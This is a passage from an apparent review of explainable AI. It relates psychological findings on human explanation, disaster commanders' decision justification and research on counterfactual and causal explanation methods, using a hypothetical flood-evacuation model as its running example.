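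People also tend to prefer explanations that cite intentional acts. Hilton and colleagues described a road accident caused by ice, where the water had come from a storm, from someone's carelessness or from someone who sprayed the road on purpose. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. People will even choose an earlier intentional act over a more recent abnormal event. For example, if a man dies of poison in his dinner, we explain his death by the poison, but if we learn that somebody put it there to kill him, we cite that act instead.

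A system that selected causes this way would need information that many models lack. If a contractor had skipped repairs to Eastside's levee, residents would probably name the contractor as the cause of the evacuation. The flood model has only two inputs, and neither includes information about the contractor.

There is also evidence that explanations can be too selective. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether their content was correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the underlying causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate picture of how the system worked, although they took more effort. Participants liked the sound but incomplete ones least and asked for more clarification. People may be content with a sound but incomplete explanation, such as one or two true causes,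 from a friend because they can fill in the rest themselves, which is much harder with unfamiliar software.

### Probability and the appeal of simple explanations

Miller's third finding is that citing a statistic explains less well than citing a cause. Miller words this as "probabilities probably don't matter", but accepts that truth and likelihood do. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. She will want to know what went wrong, preferably in her own paper. The argument is convincing, though it rests more on examples than on experiments.

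The experiments concern a different point, which is whether people prefer the explanation most likely to be true. Miller (2020), in a talk also called *Explainable AI*, describes a patient with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. The doctor considers four possible causes:

| Cause | What it explains | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped exercising | Weight gain | 80% |
| Mononucleosis (glandular fever) | Fatigue | 50% |
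| Stomach virus | Nausea | 50% |
| Pregnancy | All three | 15% |

If the first three are independent, the chance that all three are present is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. That is higher than the 0.15 for pregnancy, yet pregnancy seems the better explanation. The example appears to show that people choose a simple explanation over a more probable one.

The study behind it did not show this. Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) told participants about a woman called Cheryl with these symptoms, and participants did rate pregnancy above the three separate causes. But in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) multiplied the participants' own estimates of how likely each cause was and found the three together less likely than pregnancy. Participants may simply have chosen what they thought most probable. The percentages in Miller's talk reverse this order of likelihood.

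Lombrozo's own experiments were a better test because they were designed to keep out what people already know about illness. She invented an alien called Treda with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. Many said they chose it because it was more likely, which is a fair guess if all the diseases are about equally rare.

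She then told people how common each disease was. Many still chose the single disease when the pair was more probable, and people preferred the pair only when it was about four times as likely. In Miller's example the three causes are only a third more likely than pregnancy, so on this evidence most people would probably choose pregnancy. The talk is therefore right about the tendency, although the Cheryl study doesn't establish it.

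The preference for simple explanations is also fragile. It did not hold in Lombrozo's last experiment, when the probabilities made it clear that the complex explanation was more likely. Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation*, told 221 students how often two diseases occurred together, instead of leaving them to work it out. The number of causes in an explanation then had no effect on how likely the students thought it was, but the number of symptoms it covered had a large effect. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strong, modest or reversed depending on how the causes and effects were connected.

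People may judge explanations of real events differently. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* describes work by Zemla and colleagues, who suspected that people preferred simple explanations because the stories they were given, like the one about Treda, were contrived. They asked instead about real events, such as why China's population hadn't fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, experiments in natural settings have found that people are more satisfied with complex explanations.

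How a diagnostic system presents probabilities can affect users' judgements. If it lists 80%, 50% and 50% separately, users are likely to underrate the combination. Most of this bias may disappear if the system instead shows that the combination has a 20% chance and pregnancy 15%.

### Explanation as conversation

Miller's fourth finding is that explanations are social. It draws chiefly on Hilton, whose own summary, *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991), gives "conversational constraints" a central place. Hilton separates working out why something happened from telling someone about it. The telling has to close a gap in the other person's knowledge, so it follows the rules of ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had put these rules into four groups, or maxims:

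- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- **Quantity:** say as much as the other person needs, and no more.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people explain like this. They gave participants a police report about George, accused of assault after a fight at school, and asked them to explain to a partner why he had done it. Some heard that the partner already knew about George's character, and others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. In their explanations, participants cited whatever they thought the partner didn't know.

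Listeners rely on the same rules, which makes irrelevant detail harmful. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David. People predicted high grades when they read only that he studied 31 hours a week, and low grades when they read only that he studied 3. Adding irrelevant facts about David made both predictions less extreme. In a follow-up, this effect disappeared among participants who were told that the facts had been chosen at random. Apparently, people had assumed that the facts were mentioned because they mattered.

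A feature attribution chart can give an accurate number for each of thirty inputs and still mislead. A reader who assumes that every input is shown for a reason may give too little weight to the two that decided the output. Miller also warns against attaching an explanation to every output. As people get used to a system, its behaviour surprises them less, and explanations they didn't ask for become a distraction.

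Some early systems explained things through dialogue. EDGE, which Alison Cawsey built around 1990 to explain complex topics, kept a record of what the user seemed to know and adjusted its explanations accordingly. Cawsey tried it on only a few people, without a formal comparison.

### Should machines copy us?

Even if all four findings are correct, they are facts about people, including their biases, so they don't by themselves show how a machine should explain anything.

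Some human habits of explanation are bad ones to copy. Samland and Waldmann described a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the pens run out. Participants rated the professor as more than three times as strong a cause, although both had done the same thing. Hilton suggests that people take "cause" to mean something like "responsible". An XAI tool that copied this habit would assign blame while appearing to describe a mechanism. Explaining can also mislead the explainer. Williams and colleagues found that people who had to explain why items belonged to a category got better at typical cases and worse at exceptions.

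Miller is most open to the objection in the survey's discussion of trust. Miller writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win someone's trust or get them to act in some positive way. A flood agency could use that to defend giving Eastside residents heavy rain as the explanation, even though the model did not use rain, because hearing about rain gets people out of their houses.

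Miller replies that human explanation is a starting point, and that the findings will need refining before designers can use them and won't suit every application. His survey also offers a stronger reply, which is that people will interpret a machine's explanation by human habits whether or not its designers had those habits in mind. They will supply a foil, assume that whatever the system mentions is relevant, and perhaps look for someone to blame. A designer who knows this can prevent misunderstandings that an engineer relying on intuition would miss.

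Research on how people explain things can help designers decide which true causes to mention, and how many, even if it doesn't settle what counts as a good explanation. It doesn't support replacing a true explanation with a more persuasive one, and the objection is right on this point.

The reply also assumes that designers know the true causes. Miller thinks finding them is often the easiest part of the problem, because the model contains them. This is true of a table with four rows, but much less so of a neural network. Miller suggests giving an AI system a second, more abstract model of its own decision-making, used only for explanation, and accepts that it may only approximate the model that makes the decisions. An explanation drawn from the second model could therefore break Grice's maxim about truth while satisfying all the others.

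The experiments are also limited because many participants were explaining invented events to a researcher, with nothing at stake. People who have to answer to residents or a public inquiry for their decisions may explain themselves quite differently.

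## How disaster managers explain and justify decisions

Disaster managers have to explain real decisions, often to people who may blame them for the result. Researchers have interviewed dozens of them about how they decide under pressure, and the interviews also show how they justify their decisions later.

### What they decide and who asks why

Before a disaster, emergency managers write plans and run exercises. During one, they decide whom to warn, when to order an evacuation, which shelters to open and where to send crews and supplies. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, report that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee. Officials most often named keeping an accurate picture of events as their greatest challenge. Some feared acting wrongly,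 or failing to act, because they had misread an important sign among all the incoming data.

At the time of the study below, a gold commander in Britain set the strategy for a major incident, silver commanders from the police, fire and ambulance services chose the tactics, and bronze commanders led the crews on the ground. For *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison interviewed 31 commanders from the three services in north-west England, each with at least 15 years' experience. They asked each commander about a difficult decision that would have been hard to reverse.

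The commanders described often having to choose between saving lives and avoiding further harm, including to their own crews. Sending firefighters into a burning building may save someone inside, but it may also get a firefighter killed. Commanders imagined what could go wrong if they acted or if they waited, and sometimes kept going over the options instead of choosing one. Power and Alison call this decision inertia.

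Some of the commanders' worries were about how others would judge them. They mentioned superiors and crews who were watching, other agencies they would have to work with again, and residents who demanded to know why the police were letting something happen. One police commander expected people in a warm office to spend years "unpicking" a single decision. A fire commander brought up Hillsborough, the fatal football stadium crush of 1989, because it was still causing controversy 25 years later. Another police commander admitted that worries about what happens if a decision goes wrong sometimes delay it, and that these worries aren't really about public safety.

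Expecting to have to justify a decision can affect what a commander decides. An AI recommendation might add to this pressure, because a commander who rejects it and turns out to be wrong will have to explain the rejection.

### Deciding by recognition

Command manuals usually describe a decision as a sequence of steps in which the commander gathers information, assesses the situation, lists the options, compares them and chooses one. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, argue that emergencies rarely allow this, because information is incomplete and the situation may change before anyone can finish comparing the options.

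The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied commanders at fires, proposed a different account, known as recognition-primed decision-making. An experienced commander recognises a situation as a familiar type and so knows from experience what to expect next, which cues to watch, which goals are realistic and which action usually works. The commander imagines carrying out that action and gives the order if it seems likely to succeed. If not, the commander adjusts the action or thinks of another, considering one option at a time rather than comparing several.

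This complicates the idea that an explanation should show why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose the commander at Eastside sees muddy water at the foot of the levee, remembers another levee that looked like that before it failed, and orders an evacuation. A resident later asks why she didn't tell people to move upstairs instead. The question is reasonable, but the commander never considered that option. She may give a good answer, but she will be working it out for the first time.

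Recognition can also fail when an unfamiliar danger looks like a familiar one. In 2013, firefighters in West, Texas, fought a fire at a fertiliser depot much as they would any other building fire. Ammonium nitrate stored there exploded, and several firefighters died. Kern and colleagues defend the decision as consistent with the signs the crew had at the time, but their account is unclear about what the crew knew. They first describe the firefighters as aware of the large quantities of ammonium nitrate, and then say that this information was not readily available. A record made at the time could have settled the question.

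### Reasons written down afterwards

Commanders in the British emergency services were supposed to use a standard framework, the Conflict Management Model, both to make decisions and to record the reasons for them. They worked through the information received, the threat, the relevant powers and policies, the tactical options and the action chosen, and repeated these steps until the incident was under control. Officials accepted that in a fast-moving incident commanders might have to rely on their professional experience instead.

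Mishra, Allen and Pearman (2015), in *Understanding decision making during emergencies*, interviewed 20 silver commanders (seven from the police, seven from the fire service and six from the ambulance service) and observed several training exercises. Sixteen of the commanders had at least 20 years' experience. Some described working through the options as the model requires, but others did not. One decided in about three seconds to search hotel rooms for kidnappers. Another said that floods had left time to plan, but that at a train crash commanders made so many decisions that it was very hard to reason through and log each one.

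Some commanders said the reasons came after the decision. One said that you decide intuitively and "in retrospect you will justify that decision", because this is easier than showing the thinking that led to it. Another said that people who had taken chances would later say they had made a "dynamic risk assessment", and described this as justifying rather than lying. Mishra and colleagues conclude that commanders sometimes look for more information after they have acted, to justify the decision in the log.

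Suppose the Eastside commander asks for the river level an hour after ordering the evacuation, then writes in her log that the river was high and the levee damaged. Both statements are true, and together they justify the order well. But the river level played no part in her decision, and the log doesn't mention the earlier levee she remembered. By the standards researchers apply to AI explanations, her entry is plausible but not faithful. If she organizes it under the model's headings, it will also make her decision look more deliberate than it was.

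One commander compared the formal process to a program running in the background, which takes account of the law and the options without consciously ticking boxes. If that is right, reasons written down later may be the ones that guided the decision, rather than ones invented afterwards. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because they rely on commanders' own accounts, and commanders may not be aware of everything that influenced them. Mishra and colleagues also don't say how many of the 20 justified their decisions afterwards.

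Keeping the log up to date during an incident is difficult. Power and Alison found that fire and ambulance commanders considered it impractical, while police commanders objected less and seemed to gain confidence from the paperwork. A commander who fills in the log after the incident already knows how it ended, which may influence the reasons they give.

Some reasons also explain very little. The commanders Power and Alison studied often said, almost by rote, that their aim was to "save life", and one followed it with "blah blah blah". Almost any order in an emergency could have that aim, so it doesn't explain why the commander gave this order and not another.

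One silver commander gave a much better example of justifying a choice. Doing nothing would cause death, and the smallest response might too. The middle response would stop the immediate danger but require more resources in three hours, and the largest would create a problem somewhere else. The commander therefore chose the middle one. This justification is contrastive, with three foils, and someone who disagrees can see which step to challenge.

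Decision logs can therefore show XAI designers what commanders have to justify, but they are a poor guide to how commanders decide.

### Explaining damage from satellite images

After a disaster, analysts compare satellite images from before and after it to find damaged buildings, and AI tools can do some of this work. Shin, Holstein and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI*, studied how people explain such judgements, hoping that AI tools could learn from them. They recruited 60 crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. After about 13 minutes of training, each person looked at 10 pairs of images, identified the damaged building, rated the damage and explained the rating. The researchers found six strategies:

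| Strategy | Example of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Causal story | There are signs of flooding, so the building was probably affected |
| Before-and-after comparison | The building is gone and only its outline remains |
| Affected part | A mark around the damaged section of roof |
| Extent of damage | About half of the building has collapsed |
| Reasons for doubt | The image is too distorted to judge |
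| Damage in the wider area | One building has gone, but the others are unharmed |

Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, later tested whether these strategies help other people. Their paper also begins with a study of 60 crowdworkers, whose ages and completion times are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so they are almost certainly the same people. By both coders' counts, more than half of the strategies used were before-and-after comparisons, and fewer than a tenth were causal stories. The screen showed the two images side by side, which may have encouraged comparison.

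A before-and-after comparison shows that a building has changed, but it isn't always a useful contrastive explanation because it may not show why the damage counts as major rather than total. Describing the extent of the damage can make this clear. One participant, for example, wrote that a building had lost most of its roof but was not completely destroyed.

For the test, Morrison and colleagues kept four strategies: causal stories, before-and-after comparisons, extent of damage and damage in the wider area. The other two were too rare to provide enough examples. One of them, reasons for doubt, may matter a great deal to commanders who have to act on incomplete information.

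They then recruited 60 new crowdworkers, in four groups of 15, and showed them assessments and explanations from the first study as if an AI had produced them. Each participant saw four cases. The supposed AI rated the damage correctly in three of them, but it marked the damaged building correctly in only one of those three, partly correctly in another and wrongly in the third. Its damage rating was wrong in the fourth case. Participants first saw only the images, then the AI's rating, its marks on the image, its notes on those marks and finally its overall explanation. At every stage they rated the damage themselves and placed a pin on it.

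The table compares causal stories with each of the other strategies. It covers the change from when participants saw the AI's rating to when they had seen everything. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the strategies had the same effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Causal stories compared with | Accuracy of damage rating when the AI's rating was wrong | Accuracy of pin when the AI's rating was right but its location wrong |
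|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Better (*p* = 0.008) | Worse (*p* = 0.019) |
| Extent of damage | Better (*p* = 0.035) | Worse (*p* = 0.019) |
| Damage in the wider area | Better (*p* = 0.001) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.275) |

When the AI's rating was wrong, causal stories helped people reject it. One participant disagreed with the reasoning and went back to an earlier, correct answer. When the AI's rating was right, the strategy did not significantly affect the accuracy of people's own ratings. Before-and-after comparisons, the most common strategy, had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in any of the cases.

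These results are weaker than they look, because most strategies appeared with different images. When the AI's rating was wrong, the causal story came with a wildfire image that was one of the two easiest in the first study, while the explanation based on the extent of damage came with one of the two hardest. Morrison and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by measuring changes instead of final scores, but people probably recover from bad advice more easily when the building has plainly burned to the ground.

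The comparison of pin accuracy has a similar problem. The before-and-after explanation with the wrong location was shown with an earthquake image in which nobody in the first study had located the damage correctly. Accuracy on that image could hardly fall, so the causal story may look worse only because its image was easier.

If the change is measured from participants' unaided judgements, the strategies don't differ significantly for either the wrong rating (*p* = 0.67) or the wrong location (*p* = 0.50). Causal stories may have undone some of the harm from seeing a wrong rating, but the experiment doesn't show that they left people better off overall than the other strategies did.

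Morrison and colleagues suggest that the wrong location led people to false rationalisations that connected a correct rating with the wrong evidence. Several participants who saw causal explanations moved their pins, and confidence rose. But accuracy fell sharply as soon as the marks appeared, before anyone had read the causal text. The marks themselves may have misled people, because the first group was told to mark evidence, not the damaged building. Someone who reasoned from a flood could correctly have marked the water, and the second group may have taken that mark to show where the damage was.

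The participants in both studies were crowdworkers, not disaster managers. The first group also had to convince others that their ratings were correct, which is closer to justifying a judgement than to describing how they reached it. Because no AI model produced the explanations, the experiment can't show whether a real model could give causal explanations faithful to its own workings.

### What emergency managers want from AI tools

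Researchers have asked disaster managers what they want from AI tools, but no published study appears to have collected managers' own explanations in order to design XAI.

Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*, worked with the watchstanders in Boston who take distress calls and coordinate searches. The watchstanders were most interested in automating data entry, and they sketched stories of an AI tool doing its job well and badly. The researchers then built mock-ups. In one, a summary described a fishing boat with no oars, and the tool highlighted the words in the call transcript that had led to that description. In another, it underlined words with low speech-recognition confidence, such as "no, ours" where the caller had said "no oars".

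Watchstanders liked being able to check a summary against the transcript. They worried about callers' privacy, the time needed to correct mistakes, safety in life-or-death situations, and who would be liable if the AI failed. Haque and colleagues don't say how many watchstanders took part, and they had not yet tested working software.

Checking a summary against the call transcript is a limited kind of explanation. It lets a watchstander catch an error before sending a crew to sea, but it doesn't show how the model works. This kind of check is much easier to provide for a summary of a call than for a prediction of where a levee will fail, because there is no transcript to check the prediction against.

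For *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 US professionals and identified 136 specific uses for AI. Greenberg and Anderson held workshops and interviews with 49 participants between December 2025 and March 2026. The participants saw the most promise in predictions that support decisions, but they doubted the accuracy of current models and worried about privacy, loss of oversight and damage to human judgement. Some feared they would be unable to understand or challenge actions based on AI.

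The guidance from these discussions keeps officials accountable for decisions based on AI. One agency follows a rule of "trust but verify", under which an experienced planner checks a language model's assessment of the agency's plans. This depends on the planner knowing enough to notice mistakes, and some managers worried that their junior staff would miss them.

Greenberg and Anderson also list 14 criteria that participants considered important when choosing an AI tool, ordered by how often they came up. Performance comes first, followed by cost and user support. Explainability isn't on the list, although one question under performance is whether the vendor is open about a tool's shortcomings. Transparency appears separately, as a principle that people affected by AI should have opportunities to understand how it works. Managers may therefore trust a tool mainly because it has worked before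 and they can check its output. But the criteria are for buying a tool, and a manager who has to defend a particular evacuation may want more than a good track record.

### How well Miller's findings fit

The evidence from commanders partly supports Miller's four findings, that explanations are contrastive, selective, causal rather than statistical, and social. The silver commander who compared four responses gave a contrastive account, and argued from what each response would cause rather than from statistics. Logs are selective because nobody can write down everything during a train crash. Commanders are also very aware of who will hear their reasons. But commanders may choose reasons because they are easy to defend, whereas the experiments Miller reviews mostly concern which causes people find natural to mention.

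The four findings don't fully cover accountability. A resident or an inquiry may want a justification as well as an explanation, so a commander has to cite duties, policies and the harm that other choices would have done. An AI tool's explanation of its flood score supplies only part of this. The tool could also help by recording what information was available when the commander gave the order, since anyone writing a log later may confuse this with what the commander learned afterwards.

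What a commander didn't know can also be an important part of justifying a decision, whereas Miller's finding about statistics concerns what explains an event. "We didn't know whether the levee would hold, and waiting to find out could have trapped people" is a good reason to evacuate, even if the levee holds. An explanation that gives only the causes of a high flood score leaves out this uncertainty. The crowdworkers who gave reasons for doubt did something useful that Morrison and colleagues didn't test.

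A commander may have to explain the same decision to several audiences. Miller's account of explanation as conversation suits a speaker who can judge what one listener already knows, but a commander's audiences may include a crew that needs an instruction in seconds, another agency that uses different terms, residents who want to know about their own street, and an inquiry panel that already knows the outcome. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), a study of a proposed AI wildfire risk tool for Los Angeles County, similarly notes that making a model technically interpretable doesn't settle how to explain the risk to residents. The commander's explanations can differ in detail and wording, but they have to be consistent, because an inquiry panel may later compare what she told residents with what she wrote in her log.

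## AI methods that answer contrastive and causal questions

Eastside's Shapley values are the same whatever alternative the resident had in mind. Computer scientists have also built methods that start from her question. Some look for a change to the input that would have changed the output, and others compare what an AI system did with what the user expected.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

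Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals with the same software that trains neural networks. In training, the software adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit the examples. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, looking for the altered input *x′* that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the original input, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered input *x′*, and *y′* is the output the person wanted. The first term penalizes missing that output, and the second, *d*(*x*, *x′*), penalizes moving far from the original input. *λ* sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. The program raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*.

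For Eastside, 1 means "evacuate" and 0 means "stay", so *y′* is 0. Each changed factor adds 1 to the distance.

| Altered input | Output | Distance | Total at *λ* = ½ | Total at *λ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High river, damaged levee (no change) | 1 | 0 | ½ | 3 |
| High river, sound levee | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low river, damaged levee | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low river, sound levee | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

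When *λ* is ½, the lowest total comes from changing nothing, so the result is not an explanation. When *λ* is 3, the sound levee and the low river tie, and the formula contains no information about what people can do that would break the tie. If the agency forbids changes to the river, the only remaining answer is that the model would not have recommended evacuation if the levee had been sound.

The choice of distance measure matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average result. With an ordinary squared distance, one student would have needed a previous grade average of 8.4 and another an average of −1.6, because the measure counted a full grade point as no bigger a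 change than one point on the exam.

They recommend adding up the absolute changes and dividing each by the typical spread of that feature:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for feature *k* and the median value, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Using this distance measure also tends to leave most features unchanged. In the law-school example, it changed the exam score but not the earlier grades.

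For two Black students, the counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, but race may still have affected their predictions because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual describes only some of the things an output depends on.

### Which counterfactual to give

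A refused borrower may have hundreds of counterfactuals, and researchers have proposed more than 100 methods for generating them. Most of these methods add requirements beyond closeness. A sparse counterfactual changes few features, and a plausible one describes a case that could exist. An actionable one changes only what the person can change. A diverse set of counterfactuals offers several routes to the result. Wachter and colleagues' program can produce such a set by starting its search from different random inputs.

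Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, stress the difference between what a person can do and what could be true. A 20-year-old applicant with 30 years' work experience is implausible. A 30-year-old with ordinary savings is plausible, but a 40-year-old applicant can't act on advice to become one. Programs can enforce plausibility by searching only among inputs that resemble real cases, and they can rule out changes to features such as age. Ustun and colleagues measured each change by its difficulty for the person instead of by distance.

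Sparsity and realism can conflict. A counterfactual that raises someone's income by half and changes nothing else is sparse, but few people get a raise that large without changing jobs. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing income and career together in such cases, which is more realistic but less sparse.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) say in *Features of Explainability* that researchers have mostly relied on intuition to decide which of these properties people need. They cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which 21% tested anything on users and about 7% tested a specific property of their method. One of the few relevant studies found that people seemed to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four features, which is a reason to doubt that changing fewer features is always better.

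### "If he had" and "because he did"

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones in an experiment with 127 volunteers. A simulated app judged whether people were over the drink-driving limit from the units they had drunk, how long they had been drinking, their weight, their gender and whether their stomach was full. Participants first guessed the app's answer for several people, and after each guess they saw the correct answer. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A third group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for new people without any help.

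The counterfactual group predicted more accurately than the group with no explanation, but not more accurately than the causal group. This is surprising, because only the counterfactual explanation included an amount that would have been under the limit. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. Warren and colleagues worry that counterfactuals could lead people to trust an app without understanding it any better.

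Participants also learned more from explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, than from ones about quantities, such as weight. This suggests that "if the levee had been sound" would be easier to use than "if the levee's strength had been 0.8 instead of 0.6".

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) asked 177 people to rate each explanation as they read it. Some used the drink-driving app, and others used an app that judged the safety of chemicals, a subject unfamiliar to most people. Participants again rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. In a second experiment, where people made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, counterfactuals improved accuracy more than causal explanations did.

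Celar and Byrne draw on a theory that would predict an advantage for counterfactual explanations over causal ones. According to the theory, people who hear "if he had drunk on an empty stomach" think of both what happened and the alternative, while people who hear "because he drank on a full stomach" think at first only of what happened. The counterfactual gives them more to reason with but takes more mental effort, which may be why the advantage appears in only some tasks.

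### When changing the input doesn't change the world

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals, among other things, to tell people how to get a better result next time. The main criticism of the method is that people may be unable to make the suggested change to the model's input, and that making it may not improve their result.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera illustrate this with a bank that approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals give her a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. A rise to $85,000 would then be enough, because her balance would grow too. The calculation has three steps:

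1. Work out what her present balance owes to things other than salary: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and her score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

The counterfactual specified a rise of $25,000 when $10,000 would have been enough. In other cases, acting on the counterfactual achieves nothing. A model of rice yields might predict a better harvest from a paddy at a higher altitude, but higher land is also colder, and the cold could cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes do not affect the model's other inputs.

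They propose searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input, and using structural equations to work out the action's further effects. At a threshold of 25, for example, the counterfactual for Eastside changes both the river and the levee. If the high water damages the levee, a relief channel dug before the next flood might lower the river and so protect the levee too.

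An action can also change the prediction without improving the situation. An engineer who replaced Eastside's levee sensor with one that always reports "sound" would cut the score from 80 to 40 and leave the town just as likely to flood. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, would recommend only actions that improve both the prediction and the actual outcome. They add that advice to game the prediction may stop working when the developers retrain the model.

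All of these remedies require knowledge of causes, and *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a full causal model is often unavailable. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that nobody can guarantee an action will work without knowing the true causal equations, so they suggest looking for actions that have a high probability of working. One of their methods averages over many equations that fit the data, and the other estimates how an action affects people similar to the applicant. Both gave more reliable recommendations than methods that ignored the uncertainty.

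Even perfect equations may go out of date. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists assumptions that most methods make without stating them, including that the model stays fixed and that only the applicant's actions change anything. If a bank raises its threshold while an applicant is saving to meet the old one, it may refuse her again.

Many developers still use simpler safeguards. *An integrated explainable AI framework with counterfactual optimization for decision support* (Jahan, Maua and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for managers who want to keep staff or customers. The tool limits what can change and assigns a cost to each change. Such limits rule out impossible advice, but they don't by themselves show what else a change would affect.

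Wachter and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They left out a causal model because an accurate one is difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also argued that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors, and that a causal model adds little to this. If the bank has recorded a balance of $25,000 and the applicant has $30,000, she can see from the counterfactual that the error led to her refusal. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as descriptions of a model, but it doesn't make them reliable advice. An organisation that sends a customer a counterfactual should make clear whether it is meant as a description or as advice.

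### A causal model of a game-playing agent

Causal knowledge is easier to get in a computer game, where a program can act thousands of times and record the effects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses such records to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies.

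The method starts with a hand-drawn graph that shows which variables affect which others, and through which actions. During training, the program learns an equation for each link. To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", it follows the links from that action to the rewards. If the chain is long, it gives only the first and last links, so that the user gets the immediate effect and the final goal.

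To answer "why not build barracks?", the program calculates the conditions under which barracks would have been the best choice. It then traces the causal chain for barracks and, following Lipton's difference condition, keeps only what differs between that case and the actual one. In one example, the agent has one supply depot, and barracks would have been the better choice if it had three. The program's explanation is that it is more desirable to build a depot, and so have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The explanation omits the numbers of depots, which a user would need to predict when the agent will switch to barracks.

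The equations correctly predicted the agent's next action about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% for a simulated two-legged walker, whose movements vary continuously. The equations describe how actions affect the game, not how the agent's neural network chooses actions. An explanation may therefore give a sensible purpose for an action that the network selected on some other basis.

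Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, divided evenly into four groups. Participants watched clips of the agent playing, and those in three of the groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

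| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with every small action included | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only ("this action is likely to increase …") | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given the causal explanations scored significantly higher than people given no explanation (*p* = 0.006) or relevant variables (*p* = 0.034). People given the more detailed version didn't score significantly higher than either of those groups. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little about the agent. Even the best group was often wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

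Later methods don't need a hand-drawn graph. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate an agent, then have a language model explain an action from the branch that led to it. In a simulated search and rescue, for instance, a branch that checks only for unexplored rooms suggests that the robot is exploring and ignoring rubble. These explanations helped people predict what the agent would do. But a decision tree doesn't explicitly model causes, and participants had trouble noticing when a language model had made something up.

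### Choosing the foil

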